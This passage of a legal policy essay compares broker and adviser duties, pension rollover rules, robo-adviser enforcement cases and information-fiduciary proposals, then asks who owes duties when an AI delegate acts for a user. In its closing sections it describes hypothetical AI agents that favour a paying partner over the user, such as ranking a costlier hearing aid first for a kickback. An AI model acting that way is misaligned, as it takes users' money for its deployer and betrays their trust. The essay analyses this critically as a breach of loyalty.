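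### Three standards for the same recommendation

The suitability standard comes from *2111. Suitability*, a rule of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's own regulator. A broker needs a reasonable basis to believe that his recommendation suits the customer, given her age, finances, tax position, experience, time horizon, need for ready cash and tolerance of risk. He must also understand the product well enough to believe that it suits at least some investors. A series of trades must not be excessive when taken together, so he can't keep buying and selling in her account to earn commissions. He can't disclaim any of these duties. But the rule's text doesn't require him to compare the product with a cheaper one.

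In practice, the suitability standard was somewhat stricter than its text. FINRA's 2012 questions and answers addressed an obligation to act in a customer's best interests, and regulators had disciplined brokers who chose a product for its larger commission. But it was hard to prove why a broker had chosen a product when he could show that it fitted the customer's profile. Rule 2111 no longer applies to recommendations that fall under Regulation Best Interest, but it still applies to others, such as a recommendation to a company with spare cash to invest.

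The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, adopted Regulation Best Interest in June 2019. According to Groom Law Group's *SEC Adopts Regulation Best Interest and Related Rules* (2022), it wanted a "fiduciary-like" standard that left room for brokers to charge by the transaction, and preferred this to a single fiduciary standard for brokers and advisers. A broker must act in the customer's best interest at the time of the recommendation, without placing his own interest ahead of hers. The SEC's *Regulation Best Interest* (2019), a staff guide for small firms, explains the four obligations that he and his firm must meet:

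- **Disclosure:** The customer must receive written notice of the material fees, the conflicts of interest and any important limits on what the broker can recommend. He may give fees as a range instead of working out what this customer will pay.
- **Care:** The broker must understand the risks, rewards and costs of the product, and have a reasonable basis to believe that it is in this customer's best interest. He should consider the reasonably available alternatives that his firm offers.
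- **Conflict of interest:** The firm must disclose or eliminate its conflicts, and must reduce those that tempt individual brokers to put themselves or the firm first. It could, for example, pay them the same commission on comparable funds. It must eliminate sales contests, quotas and bonuses for selling specific securities within a limited time.
- **Compliance:** The firm must maintain and enforce written policies for meeting the regulation as a whole.

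The adviser's duty is older. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 doesn't spell out a fiduciary duty, but the U.S. Supreme Court recognised one in *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963). The defendant sent an investment letter to about 5,000 subscribers. On six occasions in 1960, it bought shares shortly before recommending them, then sold at a profit once the price had risen, without telling subscribers. The Court held that the SEC could force the firm to disclose the practice without proving that the firm had meant to harm anyone or that any subscriber had lost money. Even if the recommendations were sound, a subscriber who knew about the trading could have judged whether the firm was recommending a share for its long-term prospects or for a quick rise in price.

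The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) sets out advisers' current duties of care and loyalty. The duty of care requires an adviser to give advice in the client's best interest, which includes making only suitable recommendations. The adviser must also seek the best execution of the client's trades when the adviser chooses the broker, and monitor the client's investments over the course of the relationship. The duty of loyalty requires the adviser to eliminate each conflict of interest or disclose it fully and fairly enough for the client to give informed consent.

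An adviser and his client can agree on a narrow job, such as a single financial plan for a one-time fee. They can't agree that he won't be a fiduciary or that she waives all conflicts of interest, however sophisticated she is. The SEC also believes that a clause excusing him from liability will almost always mislead a retail client who has legal rights she can't waive, even when the contract mentions that she keeps them.

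This federal duty is less strict than the English rule in *Boardman*. An adviser may keep a commission if he discloses it properly, and the SEC accepts that a client's consent can be inferred from the circumstances, whereas lawyers need a client's signed consent to a conflict. The word "fiduciary" therefore covers duties of very different strictness, and a company promises its users less if it accepts an investment adviser's duties than if it accepts an English trustee's.

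### What happens to the dearer fund

Armstrong Teasdale's *SIFMA Evolving Standards of Care Outline* (2024) quotes the SEC staff's view that the standards for brokers and advisers "generally yield substantially similar results". That is roughly true when a firm sells both funds, but much less so when it sells only one or when the facts change after the sale.

| The situation | Suitability | Regulation Best Interest | Adviser's fiduciary duty |
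|---|---|---|---|
| The firm offers both funds, and they differ only in cost | The dearer fund fits her profile, but choosing it for the commission is a breach | Very hard to justify | Very hard to justify, even with the commission disclosed |
| The firm offers only the dearer fund | Allowed | Allowed if the firm discloses the limit and the broker still reasonably believes the fund is in her best interest | Needs informed consent to the limit, and the advice must still be in her best interest |
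| The dearer fund has a feature she needs | Allowed | Allowed if the feature reasonably justifies the cost | Allowed on the same basis, with any conflict disclosed |
| A cheaper equivalent appears five years later | No general duty to look for it | No duty to look for it, unless the broker agreed to monitor the account | Duty to consider it, if the advice is continuing |

None of the standards simply requires the cheapest fund. *Disclosure of Investment Advisor and Broker-Dealer Relationships* (2022) tested a form warning that a broker need not choose the "lowest cost, least risky, or best performing product". According to the SEC staff guide, a broker who picks the cheapest product without further analysis fails in his duty of care. A cheap fund full of shares, for example, would be a bad choice for someone who needs the money next spring.

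Cost is still the first thing to compare when two funds hold the same investments. The more expensive fund would have to average 7% a year before fees for 20 years to match the cheaper one at 6%. An index fund can't do that through skill, because it holds whatever is in the index. A broker might justify the higher fee with an included service, such as help with a pension plan, but that service would have to be worth about $1,000 in the first year and more as the account grows.

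A bigger weakness in the broker's standard is that he only has to consider products his firm sells. If the firm sells only its own fund at 1.05%, he need not compare it with the 0.05% fund sold elsewhere. The SEC guide suggests that a firm consider not recommending a product if it can't effectively reduce the conflict. But the regulation doesn't stop a firm from selling only its own products, or from paying its brokers to favour them, as long as it doesn't tie the incentive to specific securities within a limited time. The customer learns that the firm's range is limited, but has to find out for herself what it leaves out.

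The duty to monitor can also be worth a lot. Suppose the 0.05% fund opens five years after she buys the more expensive one, when her account is worth about $127,300. Ignoring tax and trading costs, if someone tells her to switch and she does, she has about $303,000 20 years after her original purchase, $40,200 more than if she stays. A broker who sold her the original fund and never agreed to monitor the account has no duty to tell her. If he agreed to review it every quarter, the SEC treats his silence as a recommendation to hold, so each review has to meet the best-interest standard.

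That last rule would fit an AI delegate well. Software can check an account every night at almost no cost, so a deployer has little excuse not to monitor. If the deployer advertises continuous monitoring, doing nothing counts as advice the client can later challenge.

### Retirement savings and the rule that courts struck down

Pension law is stricter about commissions. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) covers workplace plans, and a matching part of the tax code covers individual retirement accounts (IRAs). Mondaq's *What's Old Is New Again* (2026) explains that a fiduciary who advises on investing these savings generally can't accept pay that varies with the advice without meeting the conditions of an exemption. Disclosure alone doesn't lift the ban. The main dispute has therefore been about who counts as a fiduciary.

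Under a 1975 test, a person is an investment advice fiduciary under ERISA only if he recommends investments or advises on their value, does so regularly, has a mutual understanding with the client that his advice will be a primary basis for her decisions, and tailors the advice to her needs. Lawyers count five parts because they treat the mutual understanding and its content as separate requirements.

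The Labor Department has tried since 2010 to replace this test with a broader one. A federal appeals court struck down its 2016 rule in 2018. The department tried again in 2024 with the Retirement Security Rule, which would have covered one-time advice on moving money out of a workplace plan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOL Restores Prior 401(k) Test After Biden Rule Axed* (2026). Two Texas courts suspended the rule in July 2024, before it took effect. The department stopped defending it in November 2025, after a change of administration (Antonakakis, *DOL Rollover Requirements Under PTE 2020-02 Remain in Effect*, 2026). The courts struck it down on 12 and 17 March 2026.

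On 18 March the US Department of Labor (2026) removed the rule from the federal code and restored the 1975 test. It has "no current plans" to replace the rule. One of its officials argued that the rule had wrongly imposed fiduciary status on brokers and insurance agents who had no relationship of trust and confidence with their customers. The UK Supreme Court took a similar view of the car dealers in *Hopcraft*.

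A 62-year-old might leave her job with $400,000 in a 401(k), the common American workplace retirement plan, and meet once with a broker who recommends rolling it all over into an IRA at his firm. According to National Law Review's *Back to the Future*, one-time rollover advice will typically not make him a fiduciary under the restored test, because it isn't regular. Yet this may well be the largest financial decision of her life, and she may never have met a broker before. Regular contact is a poor measure of how much she depends on him. If anything, a client who sees an adviser every quarter has more chances to notice that something is wrong.

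She still has some protection. Regulation Best Interest covers a broker's advice on a rollover, and under the SEC guide he should consider factors including fees, penalty-free withdrawals and protection from creditors. An insurance agent who sells her a fixed annuity answers mainly to state insurance regulators.

A 2020 exemption from the ban on variable pay is still in force for advisers who count as fiduciaries. Antonakakis explains that a firm relying on it must analyse whether a rollover is in the client's best interest, give the client the specific reasons in writing, acknowledge that it is a fiduciary and review its compliance every year. Advisers who are not subject to the ban do not need the exemption, so they do not have to meet its conditions. Groom Law Group's *DOL Rolls Back 2024 Fiduciary Rule and 2020 Interpretation of Five-Part Test* (2026) reports that the Department of Labor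 also withdrew its earlier interpretation, under which a first recommendation could count as regular advice if an ongoing relationship was expected to follow.

Professional bodies can fill part of the gap. The CFP Board (2026), which certifies more than 109,000 American financial planners, published a guide to applying its fiduciary duty to rollovers, which move over $1 trillion a year. Planners should compare the client's present plan with up to four alternatives. The duty comes with certification, so it applies whether or not they advise the client regularly. It doesn't protect customers who choose a broker without the certificate.

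### Whether a stricter duty changes the advice

For *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent trained people posing as customers on nearly 300 visits to financial advisers in the Boston area. Some customers claimed to hold a portfolio that chased recent winners, which tends to generate fees. Others claimed to hold a low-fee, well-diversified portfolio of index funds, which earns an adviser little if left alone. Advisers often encouraged the customers who were chasing returns, and they pushed actively managed funds with higher fees even on customers who already had index funds. They recommended active funds in about half of the visits and index funds in fewer than one in ten. The study is good evidence about ordinary advice in 2008, but it didn't compare fiduciaries with other advisers, so it can't show what a legal duty would change.

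Variable annuities offer better evidence on commissions. They are insurance contracts whose value depends on investments and which can later pay the buyer an income. In *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, Egan, Ge and Tang examined a market with over $2 trillion in assets, in which insurers paid brokers commissions ranging from zero to more than 10% of the customer's investment. Brokers earned higher commissions on worse annuities, as measured by expenses and later complaints. Sales were about four times as sensitive to brokers' financial interests as to investors'. After the Labor Department proposed its earlier fiduciary rule, sales of high-expense annuities fell by about half, and insurers made cheaper ones relatively more available. Firms were apparently changing their products before any court had applied the rule. But the market was also changing in other ways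 at the time, so the rule may not explain the whole fall.

Courts in some states impose a fiduciary duty on brokers under common law, while courts in other states don't. *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2025) uses this difference to measure the duty's effects. It compares individual sales of deferred annuities, which begin to pay out some years after purchase, near state borders, where customers should be fairly similar. Registered investment advisers are fiduciaries in every state, so they serve as a comparison group. The duty raised risk-adjusted returns by a quarter of a percentage point a year and reduced the entry of affected firms by 16%.

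A quarter of a point on the more expensive index fund would leave the 45-year-old with about $275,600 instead of $262,800. The extra $12,800 would close a little under a quarter of the gap between the two funds. A common-law duty that a client can enforce only by suing evidently leaves a lot of expensive advice in place.

The number of firms could have fallen because a fiduciary duty raises every firm's fixed costs, such as lawyers and paperwork, which would drive some out of the market without making the rest any more honest. Or the duty could have made bad advice in particular more expensive to give. Bhattacharya and colleagues built a model to separate these effects and concluded that both occurred. In their simulations, advice kept improving as the duty became stricter. That result depends on the model, since no state in the data had imposed a duty as strict as the strictest ones they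 simulated.

Research on local government debt is more mixed. Cities and school districts hire advisers to help them sell bonds, and a federal rule made these advisers fiduciaries from July 2014. *Fiduciary Duty in the Municipal Bonds Market* (2024) found that advisers' fees didn't rise, and that large and sophisticated borrowers could then borrow more cheaply but smaller ones could not. This pattern is hard to reconcile with agency-cost theory, under which the duty should do most for principals who can't check the work themselves. One plausible reason is that smaller borrowers lack staff who can recognise a breach and threaten to sue.

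### The clients who might lose their adviser

Opponents of strict duties worry most about people with modest savings. Suppose that advising one client properly takes $600 worth of an adviser's time in the first year. If he charges 1% of her savings, a client with $200,000 pays him $2,000, but a client with $20,000 pays only $200. A broker who earns a 5% commission on an annuity makes $1,000 from the client with $20,000, so he is willing to take her on. Without the commission, she may get no advice. She could pay the $600 directly, but many people won't pay 3% of their savings for an hour or two of conversation, even though the commission costs them more.

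In Boehm's study of annuities, a ban that forced retirees to decide without advice would protect them from advisers with bad incentives, but they would make more mistakes on their own. Annuity prices would also rise, because the remaining buyers would be those who expected to live longest. The mistakes and higher prices would roughly cancel the gains from that protection.

But a ban on advice is a much less targeted measure than a duty to give it honestly. In an earlier version of their study, Bhattacharya and colleagues found that the common-law duty reduced the number of firms selling annuities but not the volume sold. Customers seem to have bought from the firms that stayed. However, they acknowledge in their 2019 working paper that a stricter federal duty would probably reduce the number of firms further. That could matter more in a small town with two brokers than in Chicago.

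The value of conflicted advice also depends on what clients would do without it. Chalmers and Reuter (2020), in *Is Conflicted Investment Advice Better than No Advice?*, studied a retirement plan for university staff in Oregon that stopped offering new members access to brokers. Many of the people most likely to have used a broker chose target-date funds instead, which shift automatically from shares to bonds as retirement approaches. Brokers' clients had taken about as much risk as matching portfolios of these funds but earned lower risk-adjusted returns, partly because brokers' fees averaged 0.90% a year. The access objection is therefore strong where clients would otherwise leave their money in a current account or buy a stock on a friend's tip, but weak where a decent default is available. It also weakens as software makes individual advice cheaper.

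### Robo-advisers already work under the duty

An automated investment adviser, or robo-adviser, typically gives a client an online questionnaire, uses her answers to assign her a portfolio of funds, and rebalances it as prices move. The SEC expects these firms' advice to meet the same fiduciary duty as any other registered adviser's. The firm owes that duty and uses the program to do the advisory work.

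In 2016 the Massachusetts securities regulator suggested that fully automated advisers, as then designed, might be inherently unable to act as fiduciaries because they did so little to investigate a client's circumstances. The SEC staff's 2017 guidance was more practical and focused on three problems.

First, a firm should explain to clients that an algorithm manages the account, what the algorithm assumes and can't do, and when people might override it, for example by halting trades in a crisis. The staff also worried about questionnaires. If a client says she wants no risk and also wants to double her money in five years, a human adviser will ask what she means, but a form just records both answers. The guidance suggested that firms add follow-up questions or flag contradictory answers for review. Finally, firms should test their code before using it and monitor it afterwards.

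Wealthfront, a Californian robo-adviser, offered to sell clients' losing investments to reduce their tax bills. This strategy fails if the client buys much the same investment back within 30 days, and Wealthfront told clients that it monitored their accounts for such repurchases, known as wash sales. According to the SEC's 2018 settlement with the firm, it didn't, and wash sales occurred in at least 31% of the accounts using the strategy. No commission was involved; the firm had failed to check that its software did what it had promised clients. It paid a $250,000 penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

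The larger case concerned Charles Schwab, a large American brokerage firm. Schwab advertised its robo-adviser as having no advisory fee and no hidden fees. But the program kept between 6% and about 29% of each client's portfolio in cash, which went to Schwab's own bank. The bank lent the money out and kept the difference between what it earned and the low interest it paid clients. From 2015 to 2018, Schwab claimed in its disclosures that it set the cash allocation using a disciplined method that aimed for the best returns. According to the SEC, Schwab's own data showed that under most market conditions the cash would leave clients with less money for the same amount of risk. In June 2022, three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million to settle the case, again without admitting or denying the findings.

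A free service can cost a client more than a paid one. In a hypothetical $100,000 account, the program keeps $10,000 in cash at 0.5% interest while the rest earns 6%, and the bank lends the cash at 3%. The client gives up $550 a year by holding the cash, and the bank gains $250 of that. If the firm had invested everything and openly charged her $250 a year, she would have been $300 a year better off. Holding some cash can be sensible because it makes a portfolio less volatile. The problem at Schwab was that clients couldn't tell how much of their cash was held for that purpose and how much was held to benefit the bank.

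A regulator would have struggled to find the pattern if human brokers had steered clients towards cash in thousands of separate conversations. Schwab's managers set the cash levels centrally, so the SEC could compare the firm's internal analysis with its public statements. Even so, the program ran for more than three years before the disclosures changed. An assistant built on a language model would be harder to examine, because a preference for one fund might come from its training and not appear in any settings. The legal definition of a conflict would still apply. The SEC's *Staff Bulletin* defines a conflict as an interest that might incline a firm "consciously or unconsciously" to give advice that isn't disinterested, so a regulator wouldn't have to prove intent in the software.

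The rules also leave a gap for brokers' software. A chatbot in a trading app can easily make a recommendation in the legal sense, since the SEC considers whether a message is a call to action and how closely the firm has tailored it to the customer. "You have spare cash, and this fund fits your goals" would probably qualify. But the ban on time-limited sales contests was written for people who respond to bonuses. A firm that wanted to push its own fund could, without offering any bonus, raise the fund's weight in the chatbot's rankings for a month. The duty of care would do little to stop this if the competing funds were about equally good.

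In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule on technology that brokers and advisers use to predict or guide investors' behaviour, including the prompts and rankings in trading apps. Firms would have had to find conflicts of interest in that technology and eliminate or neutralise any that put the firm's interests ahead of the investor's. Disclosing the conflict and getting consent wouldn't have been enough. Critics objected that the definition was broad enough to cover an ordinary spreadsheet, and that firms would give up useful tools to avoid the cost of checking them.

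The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with more than a dozen others. The objection to its breadth was fair, but a narrower rule could have covered only software that ranks or recommends investments to a particular client. For now, a firm that lets its revenue influence such software still has the same duties as before, and an adviser can still defend the practice by showing that he disclosed it and the client agreed.

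## Proposals to treat technology companies as information fiduciaries

A brokerage's chatbot is subject to financial rules because it recommends investments. Most online services aren't subject to such rules, though some know more about their users than a broker would. Suppose a man tells a search engine that he has lost $8,000 gambling and can't face telling his wife. The company could sell an online casino the chance to advertise to him on his next payday.

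In *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age*, the Yale law professor Jack Balkin (2014) proposed treating many technology companies as information fiduciaries, which would owe fiduciary duties to the people whose data they hold. His argument starts from people's growing dependence on online services, which they can't use without handing over personal information. They also can't see what happens to that information, while the companies, as Balkin and Zittrain point out, can easily watch their users.

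The next premise is that the law already deals with this kind of dependence elsewhere. A patient can't check her doctor's work, but she has to tell him private things to get treated, and he encourages her to trust him. The law therefore forbids him to use what he learns against her. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment*, Balkin (2015) concludes that online companies should owe similar duties because they keep their operations secret and invite their users' trust.

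Balkin proposes duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. These would "run with the data", so a company could share data only with others who accepted the same duties. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, a researcher paid people a dollar to take a personality quiz through Facebook. About 300,000 of them gave him access to data on some 87 million people, because Facebook's policies apparently let him collect their friends' information too. He passed the data to a political consultancy. Under Balkin's proposal, Facebook would have had to vet him, bind him to its own duties and act quickly to recover the data once it found out.

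The argument is weakest where it moves from dependence to a fiduciary duty. The car buyers in *Hopcraft* also trusted a dealer who knew more than they did, and the UK Supreme Court still held that he owed them no duty of loyalty. Balkin's point that companies invite trust supports the argument a little, because an invitation can resemble an undertaking. But according to the LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation, Not Common Law Duties*, no court had yet recognized an information fiduciary at common law, and the idea was more useful as a guide for legislators.

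### Free speech and the con artist

Balkin also had to address the First Amendment, which restricts the American government's power to regulate speech, because a company's use of personal data can count as speech. Wetmachine's *Information Fiduciaries* cites *US West v. FCC*, in which a court found a First Amendment interest in using customers' information for marketing, and *Sorrell v. IMS Health*, in which the U.S. Supreme Court applied a demanding test to a privacy law aimed at marketing. A law that simply banned selling the gambler's secret to a casino might fail such a test.

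Fiduciary law offers a way around this. If the man tells his psychiatrist about the $8,000, she has no constitutional right to sell the story, whereas a stranger who overheard it in a bar might be free to repeat it. Balkin suggests that legislators could regulate the search company more like the psychiatrist. He would also require the police to get a warrant before taking the man's searches from the company. Under current doctrine, people can lose some constitutional protection for information they give to a third party.

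Balkin doesn't want to hold a search engine to all of a psychiatrist's duties, though. A company's duties would depend on its service and the kind of trust it encourages, regardless of the company's size. He limits the duty of loyalty to a requirement that a company not act like a con artist. His paper *Fixing Social Media's Grand Bargain* defines manipulation as influence that preys on someone's emotional vulnerabilities and ignorance, benefits the manipulator or his allies, and leaves the other person worse off. The casino's payday advertisement meets all of these conditions, but an advertisement for running shoes based on the man's interest in jogging probably doesn't.

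Under these proposals, a company could still profit from what a user tells it, without the specific consent that *Boardman* would require. Balkin and the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain hoped that companies would volunteer to take on fiduciary duties. Under their "grand bargain", as Balkin (2016) describes it, a company would accept the duties, promise not to abuse users' trust, and share data only with businesses that followed similar rules. In return, a federal statute would exempt it from many state and local privacy laws.

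### Khan and Pozen's objections

The best-known critique is *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), by Lina Khan, later chair of the Federal Trade Commission, and the Columbia law professor David Pozen. Khan and Pozen agree that the law should intervene against the dominant platforms but doubt that fiduciary duties are the right way to do it.

Critics of these proposals begin with shareholders. Facebook's directors owe fiduciary duties to the company's stockholders, who can benefit from features that keep users scrolling even when those features harm users. Pozen told the interviewer Andy Fitch that directors will keep putting stockholders first unless a reform gives them "no legal choice". Balkin (2020), in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy*, replied that his model is fully consistent with managers' duties to shareholders. His argument is stronger on this point, because directors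 also have to keep the company within the law, and a duty to users would be part of that law. But Pozen's condition still matters, because a general duty to avoid manipulation, unlike a rule against selling data to casinos, leaves directors plenty of room to decide that a profitable feature isn't manipulative.

Advertising is harder to reconcile with loyalty. In *Symposium*, their summary of the article for a law blog, Khan and Pozen point out that advertisers are Facebook's only paying customers, and that Balkin has ruled out dismantling its targeted advertising business. A company that earns money by learning about its users and holding their attention has a reason to do both to excess. Balkin replies that fiduciary duties will transform existing business models. But a duty that only bans con artistry seems unlikely to do this, and Pozen notes that American law against deceptive and unfair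 trade already bans much of it. If the duty is strong enough to transform the business, companies have much less reason to volunteer for it.

Khan and Pozen also reject the comparison with doctors. A doctor applies expert judgment to one patient and can't treat her without knowing her symptoms, whereas Facebook gives people access to a communications network that could run on far less personal data than Facebook collects. Patients broadly understand what doctors do, but surveys suggested that more than two-thirds of Facebook's users didn't know that it classified their interests and traits. That makes it difficult to claim that they had agreed to it.

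Balkin had partly anticipated this objection by saying that digital duties could differ from a doctor's and be more limited. Daniel Solove, a privacy scholar who wrote about fiduciary ideas before Balkin did, complains on TeachPrivacy that Khan and Pozen took the idea far too literally. He wanted to adapt some concepts from fiduciary law to privacy rather than apply the whole body of law directly. This is a fair defence of the concepts, but it gives up much of the argument from analogy. If Facebook isn't much like a doctor, a legislature needs some other reason to regulate it, and the constitutional advantage also shrinks. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court declined to treat professional speech as a separate category with weaker protection.

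Their last worry is that a law describing Facebook as its users' loyal steward could take the pressure off legislators to break it up or restrict how it makes money. Pozen thought it telling that Mark Zuckerberg had expressed interest in the idea. Pozen would prefer to treat the large platforms as public infrastructure and their stores of data as a kind of pollution. The government might tax that data or make companies pay when it leaks.

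Balkin answers that his proposal is no substitute for competition law, and that competition law alone might make privacy worse. Ten small networks could compete by selling their users' secrets more aggressively than one large network does. His 2020 essay also proposes a tougher bargain, in which online companies would keep their broad legal immunity for what users post only if they accepted fiduciary duties, let other trustworthy applications connect to their services, and allowed regulators to inspect their algorithms. This is a good answer in principle, but Balkin is guessing that legislators who had passed the fiduciary part would still pursue the rest. Khan and Pozen's guess that they would not is at least as plausible.

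### A stricter duty of data loyalty

In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022), Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog try to define more exactly what loyalty would require. They distinguish obedience from service to someone's best interests. Lawyers owe their clients obedience, while a trustee for a teenage orphan can pay for his education instead of buying him the sports car he wants. Richards and Hartzog think internet users are closer to the orphan, because users know much less than the companies do and can't realistically negotiate with them.

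A company would owe a person a duty of loyalty when it invites her trust and controls her data and online experience, and when she exposes her vulnerabilities to it. To the extent of that exposure, the company could not process data or design its products in ways that conflict with her best interests. A legislature could write some of the duty as specific rules. It could also presume that certain practices are disloyal unless the company proves otherwise, or tell courts to resolve ambiguities in other privacy laws in favour of loyalty.

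The search company would therefore have to turn away the casino, and it also couldn't design its results page to keep the gambler clicking late into the night, even if it never sold his data. Richards and Hartzog's duty thus deals with the conflict that Balkin mostly leaves in place. They accept that their proposal would be a revolution in privacy law, and they discuss the objection that it would end advertising based on surveillance.

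The comparison with the orphan is risky because a company that decides what is best for competent adults could easily become overbearing. Richards and Hartzog reduce this risk by making the duty mainly a prohibition, so the company must not exploit the gambler but gains no authority to block his bank card.

### What legislatures did

In December 2018, more than a dozen Democratic senators introduced the Data Care Act, which would have made online service providers owe their users duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality. Its narrow loyalty clause barred a provider from using identifying data to benefit itself at a user's expense, but only if the use would foreseeably cause material physical or financial harm, or would be unexpected and highly offensive to a reasonable user. The casino advertisement would probably breach this clause, but a feed that merely wasted an hour of the man's evening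 probably wouldn't.

Congress didn't pass the bill. Benthall and Shekman list a 2021 version, a broader federal privacy bill from 2022, and bills in Massachusetts and New York that also drew on fiduciary principles, but none of these became law. The states that did pass privacy laws mostly chose a different model. A real duty of loyalty would threaten targeted advertising more than any other business, but according to *Data Controllers as Data Fiduciaries*, most of those state laws include exceptions for it and don't let individuals sue.

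India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act (2023) uses the term "fiduciary" but imposes few of the duties that term usually implies. The Act calls any organisation that decides why and how to process personal data a "data fiduciary", and the person the data is about a "data principal". A data fiduciary must have consent or another permitted ground for using the data, keep it secure and report breaches. It may not direct targeted advertising at children. But it has no general duty to put an adult's interests ahead of its own, so the European term for the same role, "data controller", is more accurate.

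The European Union's Data Governance Act (2022) comes closer to fiduciary law, though for a much smaller group of companies. It covers data intermediaries, which help people control and share their data. As Benthall and Shekman explain, an intermediary must act in those people's best interests and may not use the data for other purposes. It also can't base its prices on whether a customer uses its other services. These restrictions remove much of the incentive to be disloyal, so nobody has to judge afterwards whether the company manipulated anyone.

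### When the user delegates a task

Suppose a woman with hearing loss asks an AI delegate to find and order hearing aids. She gives it her test results and a budget of $2,500. One suitable pair costs $1,500. A second pair is no better for her and costs $2,200, but its maker will pay the deployer $150 for each sale.

Khan and Pozen's objection to the professional analogy is much weaker here, because the delegate applies specialised knowledge to the woman's case and needs her hearing test results to do so. Cheong and colleagues argue that platforms fitted agency law badly because they serve many users with conflicting interests and seldom receive a specific task from any of them, whereas a person who uses an AI agent sets a goal and lets it choose the means. Marks likewise thinks that platforms lacked the defined purpose and real delegation that fiduciary law requires. Khan and Pozen's question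 about what information a service needs is still useful, however. The delegate needs the woman's test results but not her contacts, and it does not need to keep the results for another product.

The First Amendment objection is probably also weaker for AI delegates. *NIFLA* left governments some room to regulate professional conduct that involves speech only incidentally, and ordering a pair of hearing aids is more clearly conduct than ranking posts is. A delegate that only recommends a pair would be a closer case.

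Shareholders are less of an obstacle to fiduciary duties than Khan and Pozen suggest, with or without AI. Listed companies already own businesses that owe fiduciary duties to clients, including Schwab's robo-adviser. But the cash in its clients' portfolios showed that a legal duty doesn't remove the profit motive, so regulators have to look for its influence.

The structural objection still applies almost in full. If three companies supplied nearly every AI delegate, a duty of loyalty would improve how each treated its users but wouldn't make it any easier for them to leave. The woman may have spent two years teaching her delegate about her health and finances, and would have to start again with a rival's. Balkin's demand that services connect with one another would help her more than another promise of loyalty. Loyalty to the user also does little for other people. If she mentions that her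 brother is losing his hearing too, she can consent to the deployer's use of her own information but not of his.

Delegation makes the advertising conflict worse. An advertisement in a social feed competes for the user's attention, but she can scroll past it. If the maker of the $2,200 pair pays for first place in the delegate's ranking, the payment influences the judgment she asked for, much like the affiliated hotel's commission. Cheong and colleagues regard favouring a commercial partner over the user's best option as a straightforward breach of loyalty.

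Some kinds of advertising are worse than others. The deployer could show a clearly labelled banner for hearing aids beside the recommendation without changing the ranking. If advertisers paid by the view, the deployer would still have some reason to prolong the conversation, but the user could at least rely on the recommendation. Using her test results to sell her life insurance a month later would be worse, because she disclosed them for a different purpose. Paid ranking is the hardest to defend, since it costs her $700 to earn the deployer $150. A deployer that gives up paid ranking may have to charge for the assistant, and some people will lose a service they now get free.

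Rules that cover only data might not apply to paid ranking. The deployer could put the $2,200 pair first for every customer without using anyone's personal information, and the Data Care Act's loyalty clause applied only to the use of identifying data. Balkin's duties also concern information that a company obtains from its users. Richards and Hartzog's version would work better because it covers product design as well as data processing. An AI delegate's duty of loyalty has to cover how it chooses hearing aids as well as how it uses the customer's test results.

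## Who would owe the duties when the delegate is software

A start-up built and runs the assistant that chose the hearing aids, using a model licensed from an AI laboratory. The assistant orders the $2,200 pair, the maker pays the start-up $150, and the woman spends $700 more than she needed to. The seller can probably hold her to the order even though she never saw it. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) point out that American contract law accepts agreements between electronic agents even if no person reviewed them. In their view, someone who lets a program make contracts for her can't object that she didn't know what it was doing. The woman therefore needs a claim against someone on her own side of the deal.

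### Why not the software itself

The assistant that picked the expensive pair would be an unsuitable defendant. Genasci Smith and colleagues explain that the law treats software as an instrument of the person using it, and that a program has no assets to pay a judgment. Cheong and colleagues add that it has no reputation or freedom to lose, so the threat of liability can't make it behave better. Kolt (2026) worries more broadly that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may all fail on AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale.

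A legislature could make the assistant a legal person, as legislatures have done for companies. In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan doubts that this would help. For two thousand years the law has given legal personality to things that aren't human, including Hindu idols and rivers, but these have always acted through human officeholders whom a court can find, question and replace. An AI agent sometimes acts with no identifiable human in that position, and making it a legal person wouldn't supply one. Legislators could also require each assistant to hold money for claims, but the money would come from the company behind the assistant, which would have less to fear once the fund ran out.

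In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) argues that the companies that design and deploy an AI assistant can owe the duty. Robo-advisers already work this way, since the firm owes the duty even though a program does the work. Erickson is answering some critics who conclude that nobody can owe the duty because a hammer or a stove can't be a fiduciary. Their objection is stronger when a program replaces the responsible person. In *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?*, Rhee argues that an autonomous system should not run a firm if the law can't bind it to duties and hold it accountable.

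### The case for making the company a fiduciary

An AI agent can do what its user asked and still serve the company behind it. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of an agent with a $500 limit that buys an item for $450 after finding it elsewhere for $425, because its company has a deal with the more expensive seller.

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that the company behind such an assistant owes its user fiduciary duties. His argument has four premises:

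1. The company keeps discretion over matters central to the user's welfare. It decides how the assistant behaves, what it remembers, how it tries to hold her attention and when it intervenes to protect her.
2. She can't protect herself against these decisions. She can't inspect the training data or the company's tests, so she can't verify that the assistant is working in her interest.
3. She comes to rely on the company's judgment as she tells the assistant more about herself and builds her routines around it.
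4. The company has undertaken to act in her interest, through the way it designed the assistant.

Lange accepts that discretion alone doesn't create a fiduciary duty, since employers have wide discretion over employees without being their fiduciaries. The car buyers in *Hopcraft* were vulnerable and relied on the dealer, but their fiduciary claim still failed. So the argument depends on the undertaking. Lange thinks that an assistant built for advice, companionship or support makes one continuously, by showing attentiveness and concern and inviting the user to rely on it. The undertaking is stronger if the assistant has a sensitive purpose, invites personal disclosures and is meant for long use. A general-purpose assistant that someone has personalised and used for months would normally qualify.

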